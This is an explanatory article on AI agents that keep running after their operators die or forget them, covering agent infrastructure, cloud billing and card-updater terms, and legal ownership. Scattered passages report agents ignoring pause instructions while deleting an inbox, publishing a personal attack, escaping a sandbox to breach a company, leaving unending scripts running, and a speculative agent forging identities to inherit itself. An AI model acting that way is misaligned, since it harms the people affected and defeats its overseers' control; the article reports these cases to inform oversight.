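# Abandoned AI agents that keep running after their operators disappear

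## What an abandoned agent is and what keeps it running

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions and carries them out with tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a command line. Its operator is the person or organisation that set it up, pays for it and can change or stop it. An abandoned agent is one that still runs with no operator attending to it, perhaps because the operator has died, changed jobs or forgotten about it.

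An agent can run from one hour to the next without a living or attentive operator, as long as it has a machine, a model, working credentials and money. Routine details such as server bills, passwords and bank card expiry dates would therefore largely determine whether agents outlast their operators, for how long, and who notices.

### The parts of a continuously running agent

A chatbot does nothing until someone types. An agent that runs around the clock uses the same kind of language model but adds several other parts. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues describe a typical setup in *Agents of Chaos*. In February 2026 they kept a handful of agents running for two weeks and invited twenty researchers to try to break them. They used OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a model of the user's choice to email, chat, files and a timer.

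The model usually runs on the computers of a model provider, which charges for each use, and it retains nothing between uses. The agent seems continuous because the program around the model, which OpenClaw's developers call the gateway, stores the agent's instructions and notes as ordinary files and feeds them to the model each time. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents this way for about twelve weeks, with each agent starting every session from what it had written down in the previous one.

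A scheduled wake-up is a timer that starts the agent at intervals without a human request. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* gives the current default as one check every 30 minutes, and an operator can add jobs for particular times, such as a post at seven each morning. The timer runs in the gateway, not in the model. OpenClaw's *How automations work* explains that schedules fire only while the gateway is running, but they survive a restart because the program saves them to disk. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes the same condition for Hermes, another agent program.

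Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that let software act on an account. The gateway stores them too, so nobody has to keep logging in. It can renew some logins by itself. Others are fixed tokens, which may have an expiry date, and OpenClaw's *Model failover* states that the program does not refresh them.

An agent also needs a host, the person or company that supplies the machine it runs on. Shapira and colleagues rented a small virtual machine for each agent from a cloud company. Many hobbyists use a computer at home instead, so their agents depend on the household's electricity and broadband. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, describes how an agent used by Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, began deleting her inbox and ignored her instructions to pause. Yue had to run to the Mac mini it was running on to stop it. Sometimes the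 host is also the model provider. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers scheduled tasks, such as a weekly search for outdated documentation.

The last part is a payment method, usually a stored bank card or a sum of prepaid credits.

### A single wake-up

Suppose a retired teacher has set up an agent for a local history society. It answers the society's email and publishes one post a day about an old photograph. It runs on a rented cloud machine and uses a commercial model, and the teacher's card pays for both. One morning goes like this:

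1. The timer goes off at seven. This happens only if the machine is on, so the host must still be willing to supply it. That is the first outside approval.
2. The gateway collects the agent's instructions, yesterday's notes and the morning's task into one long text. Everything it needs is on its own disk, and no outsider has a say.
3. The gateway sends the text to the model provider along with the teacher's key. The provider must accept the request, which is the second approval. Anthropic's *Claude API errors* lists the grounds for refusal, among them a revoked or expired key, a billing problem, a missing permission, a request for something that no longer exists, and a monthly spending cap.
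4. The model's answer is an action: open the inbox. The gateway logs in with a stored credential, and the mail service must accept it. That is the third.
5. The gateway passes the new messages to the model, which drafts replies. Every further action means another request to the model provider, with the same checks, so the provider has several chances to refuse within one wake-up.
6. The agent publishes the day's post, provided that the social platform accepts its token. This is the fourth approval. When a platform refuses, OpenClaw's *Automation troubleshooting* gives "unauthorized" and "Forbidden" as the errors to look for.
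7. The agent adds a line to its notes and the gateway waits for the next timer. If there had been nothing to do, the model would have returned a short marker meaning "no news", the gateway would have discarded it, and no human would have seen a thing.

A fifth party turns up less often. The teacher's bank must approve the charge whenever the host or the model provider bills the card.

Each approval in the sequence is an automatic check of a stored secret or a balance against a record. The teacher takes no part in it, so the result is the same whether the teacher is reading the posts, is on holiday or has died.

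Real agents have been less reliable than this. When Shapira and colleagues told one to check its email and respond when appropriate, it answered the same messages repeatedly because nobody had specified when to stop, and fixing this took several days of rewording. Scheduled jobs often failed until a software update on 10 February, and a person usually had to notice and restart them. Even agents told to act alone tended to ask their operators for detailed instructions. These findings are evidence against an agent running untouched for years, but the evidence is weaker because the study used an early version of the software and models from the start of 2026.

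The same agents also readily left unwanted processes running. When a researcher asked one to monitor a file, it started two background scripts with no end condition, announced that the setup was complete and moved on. Such scripts don't call a model, so they can run for as long as the machine does.

### The first failure stops the agent

An agent stops as soon as any one thing it needs fails. If its only key to the model expires in March, it will stop then, even if its machine is paid up for ten years. The rest of the evidence tests this principle.

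An agent needs less to keep running than the list of approvals suggests. The history society's agent needs its machine, its gateway, its model and the money for them. It needs the mail service and the social platform only to be useful. If the platform closed the society's account, the agent could go on starting up each morning, writing a post, failing to publish it and paying for the attempt. An agent can therefore keep running after outsiders stop seeing any sign of it. OpenClaw makes this easier because, according to *Manage automations*, a failure to deliver the message from a job that otherwise ran properly does not count as an execution error and does not slow the schedule.

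An agent can also keep running longer if its operator gives it several keys and a list of fallback models, because it then loses model access only when the last of them fails. After a refusal over credit or a revoked key, OpenClaw sets that credential aside for ten minutes, tries the next one, and later makes the first eligible again. Backups help less when the services an agent needs share a point of failure. The teacher's one card pays both the host and the model provider, so its expiry threatens both.

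When a recurring job fails repeatedly, OpenClaw lengthens the wait before the next attempt, from 30 seconds up to an hour, and returns to the normal schedule after one success. If the errors continue, it disables the job and notifies the owner, but nobody reads the notice if the agent has been abandoned. A brief payment problem may therefore have no lasting effect, while a longer one can disable the job until a person turns it back on.

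### How operators disappear

Which input fails first depends a good deal on how the operator went.

| How the operator disappears | What is left behind | Who could still stop the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Death | A working card until the bank learns of the death, then usually a frozen account; logins the family may not know about | An executor or heir who finds out |
| Lost interest | A working card and valid credentials | The operator, who no longer looks |
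| Departure from an employer | An employer that goes on paying; the agent's own keys | Colleagues, if they know the agent exists |
| Company closure | A liquidator with control of the accounts and a reason to cut costs; if the firm just peters out, nobody | The liquidator, or else the companies that stop getting paid |
| Lost keys | A living operator who cannot log in; a card that still pays | The operator, by cancelling the card, unless the money sits in a cryptocurrency wallet whose key is also gone |

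Lost interest is probably the commonest of these, since it requires no event at all. It is also the hardest to date.

Security specialists have paid the most attention to operators who leave their employer. According to NHI Management Group, which writes about software credentials, the company closes the leaver's account, but the agent's own key or token stays valid. Managers' periodic reviews of access miss it because they cover only people. A transfer to another team or a cancelled project has the same effect, and there is no leaving date to prompt a check. A ready-made security search, *AI Agents*, already finds agents whose owners have left the organisation or had their accounts disabled. Its existence suggests that the problem is familiar, but doesn't show how common it is.

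### Stopped, dormant, unattended, self-funding

Without its operator, an agent can be in any of four states, and it can move between them.

A stopped agent lacks something it needs to run, and it stays stopped until somebody supplies it. A dormant agent has not run for some time but still has the access it needs to run again. It might be stored on a switched-off machine with valid keys on its disk, or be a disabled job on a working machine. Whoever starts it gets a functioning agent with the old operator's logins, so a dormant agent can worry security staff more than a stopped one. The difference between the two is small, since an agent that stopped because it ran out of credit may need only a single payment to run again.

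An agent is abandoned in the strict sense when it runs without anyone's attention. Its timer fires, its approvals go through, and money the operator left behind covers the cost. That money can run out faster than expected. Each wake-up of an OpenLife agent cost a few cents, and when Masumori and colleagues first set the timer to five minutes, one agent spent most of its daily budget waking up only to go back to sleep.

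The fourth state is an agent running on money it earns. This case alarms people most because the agent's funds would have no fixed date on which they ran out, but it also has the least evidence behind it. The OpenLife agents started with a fixed balance of $600, and none earned enough to keep going before it was spent. The researchers then put them on an allowance. The first income any of them earned on its own was $5, from a stranger who bought a book of one agent's essays. An agent that covered its costs would still depend on its host, model provider and credentials, any of which could fail.

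An agent is abandoned when an operator who had control of it stops exercising that control and nobody takes over. Deliberate release and escape are related but separate cases. In a deliberate release, the operator starts an agent intending that nobody will control it afterwards. In an escape, the agent gets past limits set by an operator who is still present. For example, agents broke out of a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and breached the AI company Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) contrasts that case with agents that had permission to use the web all along.

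### Why the evidence is mostly indirect

An agent without an operator looks the same from outside as an agent with one. The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reproduces a first-hand account by a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a widely used Python plotting library. He rejected code offered by an agent called MJ Rathbun, which then published a personal attack on him. Nobody knew whose agent it was. The attack stayed online even after the agent apologised, which the maintainer took as a hint that no operator was around.

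The agent did have an operator, who came forward anonymously and described supervising it with replies of five to ten words. It had kept running for six days after the attack. Even with the operator's statement, the maintainer could only estimate probabilities: 75% that the agent had acted without direction, 20% that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human had written it while posing as an AI. Anyone counting abandoned agents that week might well have wrongly included this one.

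Traces on public websites have the same weakness, since they show that agents were there but not whether anyone was supervising them. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers kept finding new sites where agents had gathered, after Reuters documented thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, trading answers to a timed test on an abandoned German wiki.

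Login histories and payment records could show whether an agent has been abandoned, but hosts, model providers and banks keep them private. A single company may not hold enough of these records to tell. MJ Rathbun's operator, for example, switched between several model providers so that none could see all of the agent's activity. The operator is best placed to report an abandoned agent but, by definition, is not paying attention to it. Such agents are also new. Shapira and colleagues note that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, registered 2.6 million of them in its first weeks. That was in early 2026, so few of those agents can have outlasted an operator by more than several months.

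Most of the evidence comes from things that resemble an abandoned agent in some respect. Scenarios and legal arguments cover what an ownerless agent could do and who would be responsible for it. Contracts and account rules are more solid evidence, because they set out when a host or model provider may cut off a customer who has stopped responding. Providers also announce when they will retire a model. Surveys of idle servers and unused corporate agents give some idea of how much forgotten software stays switched on, although a server, unlike an agent, does not choose its next action. When device makers closed, or when Twitter changed the terms for automated accounts in 2023, large numbers of unattended machines and programs lost an outside approval at about the same time, which is close to a natural test of the first-failure principle. Security researchers have taken over abandoned web domains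 and storage to see what still connects to them. A few teams have given agents money and let them run, and those trials are the most direct evidence on whether an agent could ever cover its own costs.

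## Scenarios and legal arguments about agents without owners

The most developed scenarios of ownerless agents involve an agent that keeps its money on a blockchain. A blockchain is a ledger copied across thousands of independent computers, so no single company can alter it or switch it off. It can also store smart contracts, which are programs that run when someone pays the network's fee. Anyone who has the secret key to the agent's wallet can spend the money in it. Because no bank is involved, payments don't need a bank's approval and the account isn't frozen when the operator dies.

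### Bankrupt but not dead

Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, argue that such an agent could outlive its owner indefinitely. The argument has four steps:

1. The agent can go bankrupt but can't die. Its owner sets it up to earn money, for instance by trading, and it pays for its own computing out of its earnings. If the wallet runs dry the agent freezes, but nobody deletes it.
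2. Anyone can revive it. A stranger who sends money to the wallet decades later starts it up again, with no need for the owner's permission.
3. The owner's death leaves no mark. No key expires, and a dead owner's wallet looks the same as a sleeping owner's. The same is true if the owner loses the key, or if the owner is an online collective whose members have stopped voting.
4. The agent's behaviour drifts. An attentive owner could spot a bad change and correct it. Without one, notes accumulate, new models replace old ones, and the market rewards whatever brings in money. Eventually the goal that the owner wrote no longer describes what the agent does.

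If an agent's drift leads to fraud, there is no operator to sue and no off switch. Hu and Fangting point out that stopping a single rogue smart contract in 2016 required a disputed change to the entire Ethereum network.

This work is explicitly speculative design that explores the consequences of an invented future. Its closest real case is Spore.fun, a running experiment with agents that hold their own wallets, but the experiment does not test what happens when an owner dies.

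The third step is the best supported, since it describes how wallets already work. The fourth is less certain because market selection needs many agents that copy themselves and compete. A single agent that trades badly just runs out of money, and one with a fixed model and a narrow job might hardly change.

### Feral agents and the duty to name an heir

Hu and Fangting call these agents feral, by analogy with domestic animals that have established themselves outside human control. Feral animals adapt to wherever they now live rather than turning back into their wild ancestors, and they do harm because they are good at surviving there. Free-ranging cats, for example, kill an estimated 1.3 to 4.0 billion birds a year in the United States through normal hunting. An abandoned trading agent might likewise do damage while working as designed.

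The law on animals offers some precedents. It holds owners responsible for domestic animals but nobody responsible for wild ones, and legislators settle the cases in between one by one. The United States, for example, protects mustangs but treats feral pigs as pests. Many legal systems also punish people who abandon animals. The analogy is limited because a government can shoot a feral pig as a last resort but can't delete a program from a blockchain. Hu and Fangting expect outside services to control such agents instead, with websites delisting them and currency issuers freezing their funds.

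The proposed remedy, which works like a law against abandonment, is a fictional technical standard for Ethereum called ERC-42424, dated 20 February 2035. It would require every agent to have a human owner and a named heir. When a registry records the owner's death, the heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If the heir doesn't, verified humans vote on a new owner, and if too few vote, the agent passes to a common pool. The blockchain itself would enforce inheritance, whereas ordinary platforms leave it to their account rules.

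The paper then tests its own proposal against attacks, with language models helping to play both attackers and defenders. In one scenario, a thief bribes witnesses to declare a living woman dead and takes over her agents. In another, someone with a dead owner's keys suppresses the death notice and keeps the income. The worst problem is that a contract that automatically transfers a valuable agent when its owner dies gives somebody a reason to kill the owner. The defenders respond with more witnesses, a waiting period in which the supposedly dead person can object, and delayed transfers. Each fix brings back the kind of registrar or court that blockchains were supposed to make unnecessary.

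The last attacker is the agent itself. It buys false identity credentials, hires people to pass biometric checks on its behalf, and names the fictitious human as its heir. Through this heir, it inherits itself without breaking any rules. Hu and Fangting conclude that the contest is never settled, because the only answer is a stricter identity check, which a more capable agent can also pass.

Nobody has to adopt the standard. This seems a more serious problem, and they list it among their open questions. An owner careless enough to abandon an agent will probably also neglect to name an heir, and an heir may not want the agent.

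### What an ordinary abandoned agent lacks

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-sovereign agent as one that keeps itself running by acquiring and spending its own resources, without needing continuing human involvement. The paper lists four properties, which the history society's agent mostly lacks once the retired teacher who set it up has died.

| Property | What it requires | The history society's agent |
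|---|---|---|
| Operational independence | Carrying out tasks and using tools without real-time oversight | Has it, if unreliably |
| Resource autonomy | Obtaining enough money or computing to continue without a fixed human sponsor | Lacks it; the teacher's card still pays |
| Persistence | Moving or copying itself between machines, so that no single party can easily shut it down | Lacks it; the host can switch off its only machine |
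| Adaptive capability | Changing its methods or tools as conditions change | Has a little; it keeps notes but can't find itself a new host |

Qu and colleagues sort agents into four levels. This one is at Level 1, where anyone with access can end it by stopping the process or revoking its credentials. An agent reaches Level 2 when its expected revenue covers its operating cost, including model use, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. At Level 3 it also starts new copies faster than others can take them down. At Level 4 it can also revise its own strategies and code.

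The scheme assumes that the sponsor both pays for the agent and controls it. But if the sponsor dies or forgets about the agent, their card can still be charged after they have stopped controlling it. An agent can therefore be abandoned without being at all self-sovereign.

Qu and colleagues accept that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet, mainly because agents struggle to earn enough to cover their costs. But they argue that an agent only needs to be profitable in a narrow line of work, or some of the time. Hyperdimensional's *on the loose* also predicts that agents without human owners will arrive eventually, but notes that the agents that breached Hugging Face did not copy their own models elsewhere or try to obtain replacement computing power. Both forecasts concern agents built or inclined to survive, so we can learn little from them about forgotten agents.

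### A permanent ledger does not supply a model

A blockchain can preserve an agent's wallet for decades, but it doesn't run the agent's language model. Most agents rent a model from a commercial provider, which can refuse requests however much money is in the wallet. By the first-failure principle, an agent lasts only until the first part it depends on fails, so a permanent wallet doesn't keep it running after the provider refuses.

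The phrase "bankrupt but not dead" therefore fits smart contracts but not most agents. Suppose a host wipes an agent's disk in 2027 and someone sends money to its wallet in 2050. The money arrives but can't revive the agent, because its instructions and notes no longer exist.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) traces confusion about autonomous agents to two meanings of "autonomous". AI researchers use the word for a system that acts on its own perception and learning. Blockchain developers use it for a program that nobody can tamper with or shut down. Today's agents have a good deal of the first kind of autonomy. A wallet lets them make payments without a human approving each one, but it gives them none of the second kind, because administrators can still turn off the servers.

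An agent may also lose access to its money. Allen and colleagues report that payment systems for agents rely overwhelmingly on stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the dollar. The issuers Circle and Tether can freeze those tokens and do so in response to sanctions requests.

ERC-8004, a registry of blockchain agents, keeps a permanent record of each agent but holds little information about the running program. The record contains only a pointer to a file describing the agent, and the file is usually stored elsewhere or inside the pointer itself. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined all 173,473 registrations on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. On Ethereum, 53% of entries had no pointer. Only 3% of entries on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base led to a valid file that declared at least one service.

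Even those figures may overstate the number of working agents, since a file can declare a service that no longer responds. The study also can't show how many agents once ran and then stopped, because many entries were placeholders from the start.

### Models on decentralised hosts

The best reply is that an agent need not rent its model from a company. Hu and Fangting note that decentralised computing networks already sell the use of language models by contract. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) describes a fuller arrangement. Botao Amber Hu co-wrote both papers, so they are not independent support.

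In this arrangement, people around the world rent out their machines for a network's tokens. Smart contracts match the agent's job to a machine and pay the machine's owner. The job runs inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of the hardware that the owner can't inspect or alter. That area holds the agent's memory, its wallet key and the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Because the agent has its own copy of the model, it no longer needs a provider to give it access. If one machine goes offline, another could in principle take over, as long as a usable copy of the agent's memory and key survives.

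Allen and colleagues think small jobs, including running a model, are likely to be cheaper on such networks than on an ordinary cloud, but they say no systematic comparisons exist.

This answers the objection about rented models, but Hu and Rong concede that the agent remains vulnerable to a failure at any layer, from the cables up to its own software. The network also needs enough people who still find its tokens worth earning. Hu and Rong describe resistance to shutdown as a matter of degree, and an agent running on an ordinary cloud service has very little, however capable its model is.

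Much therefore depends on what the operator did before disappearing. An operator who places a model in sealed hardware on a decentralised network often intends the agent to run without control, which is deliberate release rather than abandonment. Someone who merely forgets an agent on a rented server has not taken that step. The important exception is a trader who puts an agent on such a network to make money and then dies. The feral-agent scenario fits that case well, but neither paper estimates how common such cases are.

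### Who owns an abandoned agent

Fagan (2026), a law professor, argues in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* that existing property law can assign an owner to almost any agent. Fagan imagines a company, Parent, Inc., that builds a program, Orphan AI, to find gaps between existing patents and instructs it to make a profit. Without Parent's knowledge, the program holds back some discoveries, sets up its own company, Orphan, Inc., and sells medical software based on those discoveries.

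Current law would probably block a company with no people behind it, so Fagan has to assume the law has changed. Parent would then own Orphan, Inc. under the doctrine of accession, which gives the owner of one thing whatever is closely connected to it, just as the owner of a cow owns its calf. The economic reason is that Parent would invest less in such programs if it couldn't keep what they produced.

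When nobody can trace an agent to its maker, Fagan often prefers the rule of first possession, under which a wild animal belongs to whoever catches it. Lost property is a useful comparison. A customer who finds a loose banknote on a restaurant floor can usually keep it. If the note is in a wallet, the restaurant normally holds it for the owner and may eventually keep it if nobody comes back for it. Courts generally want evidence that the owner meant to abandon the wallet before they give it to the restaurant. That condition would be awkward to apply to agents, because an operator may forget about an agent without meaning to give it up.

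For Fagan, ownership also depends on where the code is. Suppose an employee builds an agent on a firm's private server and leaves, and the agent later creates another that nobody can trace. Fagan would give the new agent to the firm, since only insiders could reach the server. If the code had moved to Amazon's cloud, the first person to gain decrypted access would own the new agent, though US law on unauthorised computer access would have to change to allow this. Hosting the code would not by itself make Amazon the owner. Fagan sees no advantage in making the government the default owner, because it would still have to capture the agent. Where capture costs more than the agent is worth, Fagan suggests bounties.

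Few abandoned agents will need these rules, because the host normally has a customer's name and card number. The history society's agent would pass to the teacher's estate, subject to the terms of the accounts, though the heirs may not know it exists.

A limited liability company in the United States can also be left without owners, who are called members. A founder could write an agreement that binds the company to follow a program's decisions, then withdraw and leave it with no members. The same could happen by accident if a sole member died. Under a uniform act that states can adopt, the company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Fagan, drawing on the legal scholar Shawn Bayern, argues that the founder's agreement may be able to override this limit, but considers this uncertain. New York's statute allows 180 days or another period set by the agreement. Even after the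 company dissolves, its server will keep running until someone switches it off or the payments stop.

### Who answers for harm

Fagan suggests that courts could hold Parent strictly liable for Orphan AI, so a victim would not have to prove carelessness. Parent could be liable even if it could not have foreseen what the program did. Courts already consider whether the people behind a system are liable. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 Florida case in which a federal judge allowed a product liability claim against a chatbot's developers to proceed after a teenager's suicide.

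An abandoned agent's operator is the obvious defendant, but may be dead, dissolved or impossible to find. Qu and colleagues therefore consider giving self-sovereign agents a limited legal personality, so that a court could fine them or seize their funds. People who enabled or profited from an agent would remain liable too, so that they couldn't use its legal status to avoid responsibility. Legal personality would do little about the history society's agent, which has no funds of its own.

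The host is a more practical target. Fagan notes that a host is generally liable if it knowingly facilitates illegal activity, so a host that learns of the activity from a complaint has a strong reason to act. On an ordinary cloud, the host can also stop the machine.

Hu and Rong argue that no single party can stop an agent on a decentralised network, even if a victim identifies the parties involved. The machine's owner can't see what is running in the sealed hardware, and the hardware's maker can't reach inside it. The computers that maintain the blockchain process every valid payment, whatever it is for.

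## Billing terms: what happens to an account nobody attends to

How long an abandoned agent can keep using its rented machine and model depends largely on whether charges to the operator's card still go through. If they fail, the agent usually stops within weeks. Otherwise, the billing terms set no end date.

### When a payment fails

Hosts follow roughly the same steps after a missed payment. During a grace period, the host emails the customer and usually blocks new purchases, while existing machines mostly keep running. Then it suspends the account and, in nearly every case, switches the machines off. Later it deletes the files, including an agent's instructions, notes and stored keys.

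Two Chinese companies publish the clearest timetables. Under Alibaba Cloud's *Suspension protection for pay-as-you-go resources*, a customer whose account falls overdue on 1 January can keep using existing services at the normal price until 15 January, and then Alibaba stops them all. Huawei Cloud's *Resource Suspension and Release* gives European customers 15 days before suspension and another 15 before deletion.

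American hosts commit to less. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, may suspend a customer as soon as it gives notice of an unpaid bill. In practice it seems to wait a while, since a reply in *My website is down even after payment*, on AWS's forum, says overdue charges don't automatically affect a machine but several missed payments can lead to suspension. Google Cloud's *Resolve Cloud Billing issues* says Google may remove machines after "a protracted period". Microsoft's *Azure subscription states* gives 1 to 90 days between suspension and deletion, depending on the type of subscription. DigitalOcean's *Late Payments* describes the stages at a smaller host but gives no dates for them. Two months earlier, DigitalOcean still had a 14-day limit on suspension.

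| Host | Date of terms | Missed payment to suspension | Suspension to closure | Deletion of files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | March to August 2026 | No fixed period | 30 days | 90 days after closure |
| Google Cloud | September 2026 | No fixed period | No fixed period | No fixed period |
| Microsoft Azure | 2024, same wording in April 2026 | No fixed period | No separate stage | 1 to 90 days after suspension |
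| Alibaba Cloud | December 2025 | 15 days | No separate stage | No period given |
| Huawei Cloud (Europe) | Undated | 15 days | No separate stage | 15 days after suspension |
| DigitalOcean | May 2026 | No fixed period | No separate stage | No fixed period |

AWS gives conflicting figures for the last stage, the time before an account's closure becomes permanent. A help article updated on 6 March 2026 gives 60 days. AWS's *Understanding unexpected charges*, as it stood in August 2026, gives 90, as does the documentation for the new account system AWS is introducing. The table uses 90 because *Understanding unexpected charges* is newer than the help article. By that figure, AWS deletes an agent's files about 120 days after suspending the account.

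Google can act much sooner than the wording of its terms might suggest. In *My VM was deleted by system due to delay payment about 30days*, a customer called elec2rak reports paying about a month late and finding that Google had deleted a virtual machine holding almost ten years of data.

A declined card doesn't always lead to a missed payment, because many accounts have a second payment method. AWS may charge any other valid method on the account, DigitalOcean tries the others it has on file, and Google Cloud lets customers enter a backup card. If a family cancels a dead relative's card, an agent could therefore keep running because the provider charges an old joint card that nobody remembers adding.

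Even an agent with its own money on a blockchain may depend on an ordinary payment card, because many programs reach a blockchain through a commercial service. One of these services, Alchemy, has the shortest deadline of all. Its *Why did I get my account suspended?* explains that the company retries a failed charge every 24 hours and suspends the account after the third failure, about two days after the invoice.

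### Whether a suspended machine keeps computing

At most hosts, an agent stops running after its account is suspended. DigitalOcean powers suspended machines down, and Microsoft deallocates them, removing the computing hardware but keeping the stored files. Google Cloud stops every service in every project that the suspended billing account pays for, although a machine may keep running briefly until the shutdown takes effect. Alibaba and Huawei also stop or block everything once the grace period ends.

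It is uncertain whether suspending an AWS account would stop an agent running on it. In about 2023, David C told a customer in *do aws still charge if your account is suspended* that AWS does not immediately terminate running machines when it suspends an account. The customer can't reach them, and any request to AWS's own services fails. That would stop an agent that rents its model through AWS, but one that uses an outside model provider might keep working if its machine could still connect to the internet.

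Customers' own reports, however, mostly describe machines that stopped. *FOR TWO DAYS, MY ACCOUNT IS LOCKED AND EC2 IS DOWN* describes a stopped machine, and *AWS account still suspended 5 days after payment production impacted* describes a business whose applications were offline. In *Urgent EC2 instances running but inaccessible after overdue payment cleared*, the machines still appeared as running, but their owner couldn't reach them. These reports are a biased sample, since customers whose machines keep working have little reason to post on a support forum. They show that suspension often stops a machine on AWS, but not how often it leaves one running. Any extra running time is probably limited to the 30 days before the account closes and the customer loses access to all services.

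If AWS does leave an agent running, the family can't remove it during those 30 days, because AWS doesn't let customers delete anything in a suspended account and its support staff won't delete it for them.

Paying the debt can also restart an agent. AWS reactivates services within minutes of a full payment by credit card, and Alibaba resumes whatever it has stopped but not yet released. Microsoft says most Azure resources resume automatically. An executor who settles a dead person's bills could therefore restart an agent without knowing it existed. That is less likely at DigitalOcean or Google, where somebody has to switch the machines back on by hand.

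Paying an overdue bill doesn't always restore service immediately, though. Shah (2026), in *Azure late payment made how long before service is up?*, describes a company whose payments lapsed because an employee had left. Its applications went down and were still down after the company paid.

### Prepaid credits and auto-reload

Model providers mostly avoid unpaid bills by charging in advance. New OpenAI accounts and most Anthropic ones use prepaid credits, which the agent spends as it uses the model. According to OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing* and Anthropic's *How do I pay for my Claude API usage?*, purchased credits expire after one year and neither company will extend them.

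There are a few exceptions. OpenAI credits bought in Japan after 13 November 2026 expire after 180 days. Some Anthropic subscription plans include monthly credits, and unused credits expire at the end of each billing cycle.

An agent that relies on a single purchase of credits can therefore run for at most a year. If the operator buys *B* dollars of credits and the agent spends *r* dollars a day, the credits last *B*/*r* days or 365 days, whichever is shorter. At 25 cents a day, $50 lasts 200 days. At the same rate, $500 would cover more than five years, but the agent would stop after one, with about $409 unspent.

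Auto-reload removes both limits for as long as the stored card works. It charges the card whenever the credits fall below a set level, so the balance never reaches zero. Each reload also buys new credits that last a year, and an agent that buys $5 at a time spends them long before they expire.

OpenAI turns auto-reload on by default when a customer sets up billing, and a customer who doesn't want it has to turn it off before confirming the purchase. Anthropic's customers must set it up themselves. Once they do, Anthropic's *Supplemental Credit Terms* (2024) authorise the company to charge the card repeatedly until the customer opts out, so the charges can continue after the customer dies. The default probably matters a good deal, since people who forget about an agent are also likely to have accepted the standard settings.

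OpenAI customers can set a monthly limit on reloads, which caps the rate of spending but doesn't set an end date. An agent that reaches the limit on the 20th loses access to its model when the remaining credits run out and can regain it the next month. By then, OpenClaw may have disabled the job because of repeated errors.

Strangers can't easily help an agent whose credits have run out, because OpenAI's *Service credit terms* and Anthropic's both forbid customers from transferring credits to one another. A stranger would have to get into the operator's account and buy more.

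An agent whose model use is prepaid can still stop because another bill goes unpaid. Google's prepaid credits for its Gemini models also expire after a year. If the customer's ordinary cloud bill goes unpaid and Google Cloud suspends the billing account, Gemini stops working too, even if credits remain.

### How a charge survives a new card

Bank cards expire after a few years, so it would be natural to expect every forgotten account to lapse by then. Card networks have largely removed that safeguard. Visa runs a service called Visa Account Updater, which works like this:

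1. A bank replaces a customer's card and sends Visa the new number or expiry date.
2. Before the next charge, the merchant or its payment processor asks Visa for the current details. Under a newer arrangement, Visa sends each change to the processor as soon as the bank reports it.
3. Visa returns the new details, or a notice that the account has closed, or advice to contact the cardholder.
4. The merchant updates its records, which Visa requires within five days, and charges the new card.

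The cardholder takes no part in this. GoDaddy's *About credit card Account Updater programs* says that the company, which sells web hosting and domain names, uses Visa's and Mastercard's services, and describes a similar one at American Express.

According to KeyPoint's *Visa Account Updater*, written for the customers of a Californian card issuer, the system excludes cards replaced because of reported fraud, and some merchants don't take part. Cardholders can also opt out. In *Reactivation time after billing suspension*, a Google Cloud customer reports losing service because a card had expired. A card's expiry will therefore stop some abandoned agents but not others.

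Newer card services could either keep an abandoned agent's payments going or help its operator notice them. PYMNTS's *Visa Moves to Fix What Consumers Hate About Subscriptions* (2026) describes plans to move all of a customer's stored card details to a new card automatically, which would prevent some of the payment failures that follow a card change. Visa has also built a hub that lists a cardholder's subscriptions, which may help living operators who have forgotten an agent, if they check it.

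### When the bank learns of a death or insolvency

A bank usually learns of a customer's death from a relative or an executor. It then normally cancels the card and freezes any account held in the dead person's name alone until somebody proves authority over the estate. The details vary by bank and country. A joint account usually stays open for the survivor, and charges to the survivor's card usually continue.

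The host and the model provider may never find out why the payments stopped. Visa's service passes on new card numbers, new expiry dates, closed accounts and advice to contact the cardholder, but it doesn't report deaths, so the host can't tell a customer who has died from any other customer with a closed card.

Insolvency can give the host grounds to suspend an account, whatever the liquidator does. AWS may suspend a customer that enters bankruptcy or liquidation, or that has "ceased to operate in the ordinary course", even if it has paid every bill. The last condition would cover a small firm that gradually stops operating without formal proceedings. But AWS would have to notice, and it has little reason to check on a customer who pays on time.

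Under Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines*, Google immediately marks a project for deletion if it no longer has an owner, for example because the owner's Google account has been deleted. Several exemptions apply, including activity in the project's logs and a link to a billing account. A working agent with a valid payment card could meet both, so the rule mainly removes projects that are already inactive.

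An executor who finds a charge on a bank statement can't assume that an agent is still running. Some AWS customers commit to a machine or a level of spending for a fixed term in return for a discount, and AWS keeps billing them until the term ends, even if they close the account.

### How long people pay without noticing

The best evidence on how long people keep paying after they lose interest comes from consumer subscriptions. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) studies ten services, including entertainment, home security and newspapers, using records from a large American card network.

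The method relies on payment cards being replaced. A subscriber who does nothing normally stays subscribed, but when a card expires or goes missing, the subscriber typically has to enter the new card's details to keep the subscription. If many people leave at that point, many of them had been paying for something they no longer wanted enough to renew.

Einav and colleagues selected accounts whose card had been replaced 6, 12 or 18 months after the subscription began, and followed each for about two years. After they dropped the first month, which often works as a trial period, they had 635,021 account-service pairs. In an average month, 2% of the original subscribers left, compared with 8% a month in the two months around a card replacement. One service lost more than 30% of its subscribers at that point.

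Spending on the replaced accounts dipped for a month and then recovered almost completely. Spending on groceries, which nobody in the data buys by subscription, recovered in full. This suggests that the main explanation is not that people moved their subscriptions to another card while they waited for the new one.

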